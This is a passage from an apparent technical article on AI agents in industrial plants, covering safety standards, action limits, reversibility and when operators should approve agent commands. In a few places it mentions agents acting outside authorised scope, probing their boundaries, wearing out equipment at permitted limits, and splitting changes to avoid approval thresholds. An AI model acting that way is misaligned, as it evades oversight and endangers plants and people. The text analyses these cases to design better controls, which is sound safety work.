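| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Engineers can use known failure rates to calculate the chance that a valve or sensor will fail. Software errors are present from the start rather than caused by wear, so the standards require a disciplined development process, with a complete specification, a design that others can review, tests for each requirement and an assessment of every later change.

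A learned model fits this process badly. Its behaviour comes from training data and millions or billions of numerical weights, so a reviewer cannot trace a decision to a line in the specification. Retraining can change responses that nobody meant to change. A language model's answers can also vary, so passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again.

Testing alone can hardly make up for this. If a model passes $n$ independent and representative tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its chance of failure is below $p$ once

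$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05 .$$

The model must pass about 300 tests for SIL 2, where $p$ is 0.01, and about 3,000 for SIL 3, where $p$ is 0.001. Since the plant needs the function at most once a year, collecting these tests from normal operation would take centuries. A simulator can run them in days, but only for faults that engineers have thought to simulate, and they would have to repeat the tests for each new version of the model.

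The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. The entry predates today's language models. A developer may justify an exception, but would still have to overcome the problems of specification and testing.

The standards are much easier to satisfy if the agent has no part in the safety function, but IEC 61511 still affects how engineers account for the agent. Under the 2016 edition, they cannot assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless the system meets the standard. An agent that writes setpoints to that system deserves at least the same caution. Four years of trouble-free operation, as at ENEOS Materials, would not justify assuming a lower failure rate.

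The same edition limits the risk reduction engineers can claim for protection outside the safety system, such as a gate in the ordinary control system, to a factor of ten. In the earlier example, a gate and a trip with independent failures limited overflows to one in 1,000 years. If engineers may assume only that the gate stops nine out of ten dangerous commands, the limit becomes one overflow in 100 years. To claim more, they would have to build the gate to the standard, which is feasible for a few fixed comparisons but much harder for a digital twin.

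### First standards for AI and functional safety

ISO and IEC addressed this gap in 2024 with a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. The report classifies an AI system first by its role. A model that decides when to trip the tank is part of the safety function, while an agent that sets the inflow is outside it but can still affect it by making the trip act more often. An agent belongs in the lowest category only if engineers have separated it well enough to prevent any such effect.

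The report also classifies AI systems by how well existing methods suit them. Developers can assess some systems, such as a small model whose behaviour they can check completely, entirely under current safety standards. Others need additional methods to show that they have the necessary properties. No known methods are sufficient for the rest, which would probably include a large language model in charge of a trip.

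ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a technical specification meant to turn this analysis into requirements, with further parts for guidance and examples. It was still a draft in 2025, so engineers should check which parts have since been published before citing it in a contract. Even after publication, it would be voluntary unless a contract or law adopted it. In December 2025, CISA and its partners said that international AI standards were mostly suited to IT, and that AI systems might not meet the safety standards required in plants.

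### Which properties the texts require

The table compares what each text demands or recommends. It leaves out TR 5469, which has no requirements, and TS 22440.

| Text | Who must comply, and from when | Bounded | Observable | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners, December 2025 | Nobody; advice to infrastructure owners | Safe operating bounds | Logs of inputs, outputs and decisions | Return to non-AI control |
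| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Nobody; advice to organisations that use agents | Minimum permissions, hard constraints | Logs and live monitoring | Classification by reversibility |
| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers, from 20 January 2027 | Defined task and movement space | Records of safety decisions | Correction at all times |
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | Providers and users of high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 | Risk management, but no action envelope | Automatic logs | Ability to override or reverse an output |
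| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Nobody directly; contracts and regulators can require them | Specified trip points and response times | Fault detection and regular tests | A safe state and a controlled reset |

None of the texts in the table defines reversibility for plant actions. The Machinery Regulation uses the word only for injuries, requiring the Commission to consider how reversible the harm to a person would be when deciding which machines need stricter assessment. The correction that Annex III requires could mean moving to a new safe condition without returning to the old one. The safe state in IEC 61511 is also a new state, often a shutdown that is expensive to undo.

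The AI Act's wording comes closest to defining reversibility, but reversing an output may only mean restoring a command, even if a tank has passed its limit in the meantime. An owner who wants to allow only reversible actions therefore has to define "reversible" in the plant's own rules, with a target state, a deadline and a maximum cost.

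## Are bounded, observable and reversible actions safe to leave to an agent?

Suppose a plant owner has written such a definition, engineers have drawn up an action envelope, and a gate with a sound forecast checks every command. An operator who still had to approve each action would seem to add only delay. The argument for letting the agent act alone has five premises:

1. The limits cover every serious hazard.
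2. The gate knows the plant's state well enough to apply them.
3. People or software will notice a mistake in time.
4. They can then undo it.
5. What holds for each action also holds for the whole sequence of actions.

If all five are true, the agent's mistakes can waste time and money but cannot destroy equipment or hurt anyone. The argument's conclusion is that nobody needs to approve such actions in advance.

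### A limit in the wrong place

In April 2010 a heat exchanger ruptured at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and the explosion and fire killed seven people. Hot hydrogen had cracked the exchanger's carbon steel. Refineries predict this kind of damage with the Nelson curves, which the American Petroleum Institute (API) bases on past experience. Conditions below the curve for a given steel count as safe. CSB (2014) reconstructed the conditions in the exchanger and found that the failed part had probably operated below the curve for carbon steel.

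A gate that enforced this curve perfectly would have allowed the conditions that led to the rupture. API has since added a new curve for carbon steel without heat treatment after welding, but according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*, damage at Anacortes had occurred below that curve as well. API says industry also uses a design margin of 50 °F (28 °C). A margin helps only if it is larger than the error in the limit, and nobody knows that error in advance. The investigators preferred equipment made of steel with more chromium, which resists the damage and makes the plant much less dependent on the curve.

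### Finding and correcting a mistake in time

A correct limit also fails if people or software compare it with the wrong numbers. The refinery had judged the exchangers by their design temperatures. Even the old curve, which was badly placed, could have given a warning if the refinery had used measured temperatures instead. CSB wrote, in reply to a comment on its draft report, that measured inlet temperatures would have shown at least part of two exchangers above the curve, and that this would probably have prompted action.

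Sensor faults can also make a gate give the wrong result, sometimes without leaving any trace in the data. One response is to stop the agent whenever the gate's result is uncertain. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this default for agents in IT systems, with a person deciding the uncertain cases. In a plant, stopping the agent leaves the last setpoint in effect, so the plant also needs a tested fallback. Requiring more certainty before the agent can act means the fallback runs the plant more often.

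Some mistakes stay hidden for years. AIChE's *Effects from Changes May Take Years to Appear* describes a tank explosion at a facility. More than ten years earlier, the facility had rerouted a waste stream to recover amine from it. Flammable liquid collected on top of the amine in the tank. Some operators knew this and occasionally drained the liquid, but the facility never documented the practice.

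A defender of the argument can fairly answer that no setpoint envelope would let an agent reroute a stream, and that management of change exists for such cases. But the operators noticed the symptom and dealt with it, which kept the people who could have removed the hazard from seeing it. An agent that learned to drain the tank regularly would have the same effect.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) gives a quick way to rule out undoing a mistake within a budget $k$:

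$$h(s')>k\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; c^*(s'\to s)>k .$$

Here $c^*$ is the lowest cost of returning from state $s'$ to state $s$, and $h$ is an estimate that never exceeds $c^*$. If $h$ is over budget, there is no way back to $s$ within the budget.

The tank is at 72.5% after the agent has held the inflow at 70 m³/h for 15 minutes, starting from a level of 67.5%. An optimistic estimate ignores the step limit and drops the inflow to 40 m³/h immediately, which brings the level back in half an hour. If the owner allows only 20 minutes for recovery, the gate can reject the action without a simulation. If the owner allows an hour, the estimate is too optimistic to show whether the tank will recover in time, because the real recovery takes two and a half hours.

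### Twenty changes that nobody can undo together

An agent makes twenty small changes to a distillation column's temperature in one morning. After each change, the column produces 4 m³ of off-specification product while it settles. This liquid goes to a storage tank, where it keeps for five days, and the plant can blend 4 m³ back into good product in 12 hours. An operator could therefore reverse each change by restoring the temperature and letting the plant blend in the 4 m³.

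After twenty changes, the storage tank holds 80 m³. Blending all of it takes 240 hours, or ten days, so about half spoils before it can be blended. The column's temperature may even be back where it started, so the changes would not have exceeded a limit on net change.

It helps to set a cumulative limit on the resource that reversals use. If the gate blocks any change that would take the stored volume above 40 m³, the plant can always blend the liquid in time. However, the first ten changes may use up the allowance and prevent the agent from making a more useful eleventh.

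Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, tested a similar remedy in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerated $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure a day. When a price alert prompted many agents to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the total exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the tolerance. The remedy was a shared account that deducted, before each order, a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after recovery. It kept the total within the tolerance in all 300 runs.

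The account also blocked useful orders. It admitted only 14% of the orders that followed the alert, and once the budget was gone, ordinary purchases had to wait for the next period. Letting an authority approve a limited number of recorded exceptions restored later purchases to 93% but added $75,000 of exposure. Halting the agents once losses appeared was less effective. Exposure ended slightly above the tolerance when the losses were visible immediately, but at 2.2 times the tolerance when they became visible after a delay, and many effects in a plant take hours to appear.

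The charges also have to be the right size. When they were half that size, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerance, and 59% did when the alert also made recovery harder. A plant can face the same problem, for instance if a power failure upsets several units and slows the blending at the same time.

People also produce such sequences without AI agents. In December 1999 a Cessna lost all engine power just after take-off at Moorabbin airport in Australia, and operators had to ground up to 5,000 piston-engined aircraft. Investigators traced the problem to cumulative changes in how a refinery made the fuel, as Kerin (2022) recounts in *It All Adds up...the Impact of Cumulative Changes on Safety and Production*.

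Engineers call this creeping change. Goff and Holroyd (2017), in *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology*, propose periodic reviews to find it, because each change is too small to prompt a hazard study. Their three trial reviews took a day each and involved more participants than a conventional study. At a gas-fired power station, the team examined a steam dump that had become troublesome because the station was using it more often than its designers had intended. An agent could easily cause that kind of change, and a numerical limit would catch it only if somebody was counting how often the equipment operates.

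### Two agents on one steam header

A steam header is a pipe that distributes steam from the boilers to several units. Suppose the boilers supply at most 100 tonnes an hour (t/h). One agent runs a distillation column and may use up to 60 t/h, and another runs a dryer and may use up to 55 t/h. Each currently uses 45 t/h. On a cold morning both go to their maximum, for a total of 115 t/h. If the system holds 2 tonnes of steam in reserve above its lowest acceptable pressure, the 15 t/h shortfall uses up the reserve in eight minutes. Every unit on the header then loses heat, including those without an agent.

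Both agents stayed within their envelopes, and each could have reversed its command in seconds. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this problem, while conceding that the observation is old: two agents that cannot reach a forbidden state separately may reach it together. Engineers therefore cannot infer that a system is safe from checks on its parts, but they can still check the whole system, which for the header requires only one addition.

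Suppose two agents each request 8 t/h more at the same moment, and two gates compare the requests with the present total. Each gate calculates 90 + 8 = 98 t/h and admits the request, so consumption rises to 106 t/h. To prevent this, a single gate has to handle the requests one at a time and reserve steam for the first before it tests the second. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets the same condition for a gate that keeps a record of earlier actions and blocks forbidden combinations. Its guarantee also requires a complete list of those combinations.

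Engineers could instead give each agent a fixed share of 50 t/h. This is simple and safe, but if the dryer needs only 35 t/h, the column cannot use the other 15. Flexible sharing can be too slow. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* describes a scheme in which a coordinator raises the price of a shared resource until the units use less. Like any upper layer, the coordinator has to be five times slower than the controllers below it. If the units' own controllers take three minutes to settle, the coordinator needs 15 minutes, but the header's reserve lasts only eight. The study addresses this with an override that makes a preselected unit cut its consumption immediately, so that unit bears the disturbance.

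How quickly the boilers can change their output also limits the agents. *A Hierarchical Architecture for the Coordination of an Ensemble of Steam Generators* (2020) divides the total demand among several boilers according to their working ranges, and restricts how far a boiler's input may change in one step. A shared limit for the header should therefore also cap how fast the agents may increase their demand, because boilers that can supply 100 t/h may need time to get there from 90.

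### An agent that stays at its limits

Suppose an agent is rewarded for throughput and controls a reactor that makes more product at higher temperatures. The operating limit is 150 °C. Operators used to run the reactor at about 140 °C, but the agent raises it to 150 °C and keeps it there. The agent breaks no rule, and a conventional optimiser would probably do the same.

The operators' habit may have protected the equipment, though nobody wrote this down. If a tube lasts 20 years at 140 °C and the rate of damage doubles with every 10 °C, it lasts only 10 years at 150 °C. No single command or reading looks abnormal in the meantime. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of agents that over-optimise when nobody clearly enforces their boundaries, but here the agent wears out the tube without crossing the boundary, which the gate enforces perfectly.

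A margin would help. If engineers limited the agent to 145 °C, the tube would last about 14 years, and the plant would give up half of the extra output if output rises linearly with temperature. They could instead allow 150 °C for a tenth of the time and require 140 °C otherwise. The tube would then last about 18 years, but the plant would keep only a tenth of the extra output. Engineers could also subtract a penalty for wear from the agent's reward and let it balance output against wear. This works only if they can estimate the wear, and at Anacortes the accepted method would have underestimated the risk.

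### A fault with no good action inside the envelope

Suppose a cooling coil inside the tank bursts and adds 25 m³/h of water. The drain removes 50 m³/h, and the agent is not allowed to set the inflow below 40 m³/h, because the pump upstream overheats at lower flows. Even at that minimum, the level rises by 15 points an hour. From 65%, it reaches the operating limit in one hour and the trip point in two. The right response is to stop the pump and close the inlet, which would lower the level by 25 points an hour, but the agent is not allowed to do either.

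The rule that protects the pump and the rule that limits the level are each sensible, but together they now leave no permitted action, as happened earlier with the step limit. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) notes the same problem for barrier functions.

The agent should call a person, who has an hour to find the leak and act. The plant therefore needs someone on duty around the clock who can diagnose an unfamiliar fault, and who will also get some false alarms. Engineers also have to let the agent give up. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) argues that an agent with an impossible task needs an authorised way to end it, such as reporting that it is blocked, because an agent that keeps searching is more likely to probe its boundaries. Frontier models did act outside their authorised scope in tests in 2026, which is a reason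 to enforce limits outside the model.

Engineers could also authorise the agent to stop the pump and close the inlet in an emergency. That saves time, but a wrong diagnosis would interrupt production. They can limit the damage by letting the agent close the inlet but not reopen it. This works for the tank, but not for a furnace whose metal solidifies when the heater is off.

### What an approver could add

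These cases show that the argument is wrong as stated, but they do not all support prior approval. The staff at Anacortes relied on the same curve a gate would have used, so an approver would probably have accepted the same temperatures. An operator who sees only a faulty level reading has no more information than the gate. Software can add up two steam demands more reliably than a tired person. The remedies in these cases are better equipment, independent sensors and shared limits.

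Approval adds safety when the approver has information that the gate lacks or can take actions that the agent isn't allowed to take. With the burst coil, a person can walk to the tank, stop the pump and close the inlet. A person can also ask why a column needed twenty changes in one morning. An approver would add little to a routine change in the tank's inflow if the gate has been tested, the second sensor is good and every shared limit has room left. The agent can reasonably act alone in that case.

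### How much authority to grant

People in the industry disagree about how far this permission should go. Honeywell's Russ Ford wants agents to begin with repetitive, data-rich work that follows well-defined procedures and has clearly understood outcomes. He told BizTech that "any operational action must remain constrained by deterministic rules" and that people should stay involved in new situations where past data provide too little context. In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, Ford (2026) adds that an agent should gain authority in stages, from warning operators to closed-loop control, with each stage providing evidence for the next. He describes the Borouge pilot as the furthest along, and says that the agent there corrected abnormal situations "with minimal operator oversight".

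Atos starts from the opposite default in its article, arguing that AI outputs "should not automatically become operational actions" and that decisions and execution should remain under human control. It later makes an exception for routine, low-impact and reversible actions within strict boundaries. But it also recommends human approval for actions whose impact is "limited, reversible and well understood", so an owner cannot tell from the article whether a reversible action needs approval.

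In the framework published by the Digital Twin Consortium, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley rely on software design for safety. The agent proposes an action, a separate component validates it, and no path through the code may allow an action beyond a critical limit. They consider monitoring alone insufficient. They want autonomy to match human roles and the danger involved, with more safety structure for agents that have more freedom. The framework carries a disclaimer that these opinions are their own and not necessarily the Consortium's.

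Ford, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, and Atos all want fixed limits that the agent cannot override, but they disagree about what can replace a person's approval. Ford accepts a record of good performance, while van Schalkwyk and Whiteley accept a structure that makes the forbidden action impossible. Atos would still require a person's approval in most cases.

Each answer has a weak point. An agent's good record of refilling the tank is poor evidence of what it will do when a coil bursts. A structure that enforces limits also enforces wrong ones, such as a misplaced Nelson curve. Human approval depends on operators paying attention, which they can't do indefinitely. Government guidance quoted by CyberScoop makes humans "ultimately" responsible for functional safety, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because the engineer who sets a limit and the operator who approves a command are both human.

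Most industrial agents only monitor equipment and notify people, as the IEEE Computer Society also notes, so the disagreement is still mostly about the future.

### Matching authority to risk

Owners do not have to choose one rule for all actions. Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, proposes three zones. The agent proceeds alone with familiar, low-risk actions, pauses for a quick confirmation when the risk or novelty is moderate, and hands high-risk or very unusual cases to a person. Panigrahi is an executive at a company that sells software to manufacturers and offers no trial of the scheme, but it fits the cases above. For the tank, it might look like this:

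| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Forecast peak of at most 75%, recovery within three hours, level sensors agree | The agent changes the inflow alone |
| Forecast peak between 75% and 80%, or a recovery that needs another unit's capacity | The agent waits five minutes for the operator, then the gate starts the back-off |
| No permitted action keeps the level below 80%, or the agent wants a wider limit | A person decides while the back-off runs |

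As with the watchdog's timer, the gate has to include the five-minute wait in its forecast.

The zones save operators time. An operator who spends two minutes on each of the agent's 96 daily proposals would need more than three hours to approve them all, but only about 20 minutes if one in ten needs confirmation. Panigrahi argues that too many requests make a plant less safe, because operators begin to approve them by reflex. Too few requests are also dangerous, because an error can grow unnoticed until it appears as scrap or downtime.

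An agent can also stay in the lowest zone, deliberately or not, by splitting a large change into small ones. In Mohammadi's simulation, a $1.5 million transfer split into small payments passed the individual checks in full. The shared account let through only $459,000, however finely the sender divided the sum. The thresholds for the tank should therefore apply to the combined effect of recent changes.

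Panigrahi wants the people who run the process to set these thresholds, because a supplier does not know how much harm a missed warning can do on a particular line. They can then check whether the cases the agent flags as uncertain are the ones that later need correction. If operators have approved 200 paused proposals in a row without a change, either the threshold is too strict or they have stopped reading the proposals. A supervisor can find out which by blocking the connection to the plant, slipping a few bad proposals into the queue, and counting how many the operators approve.
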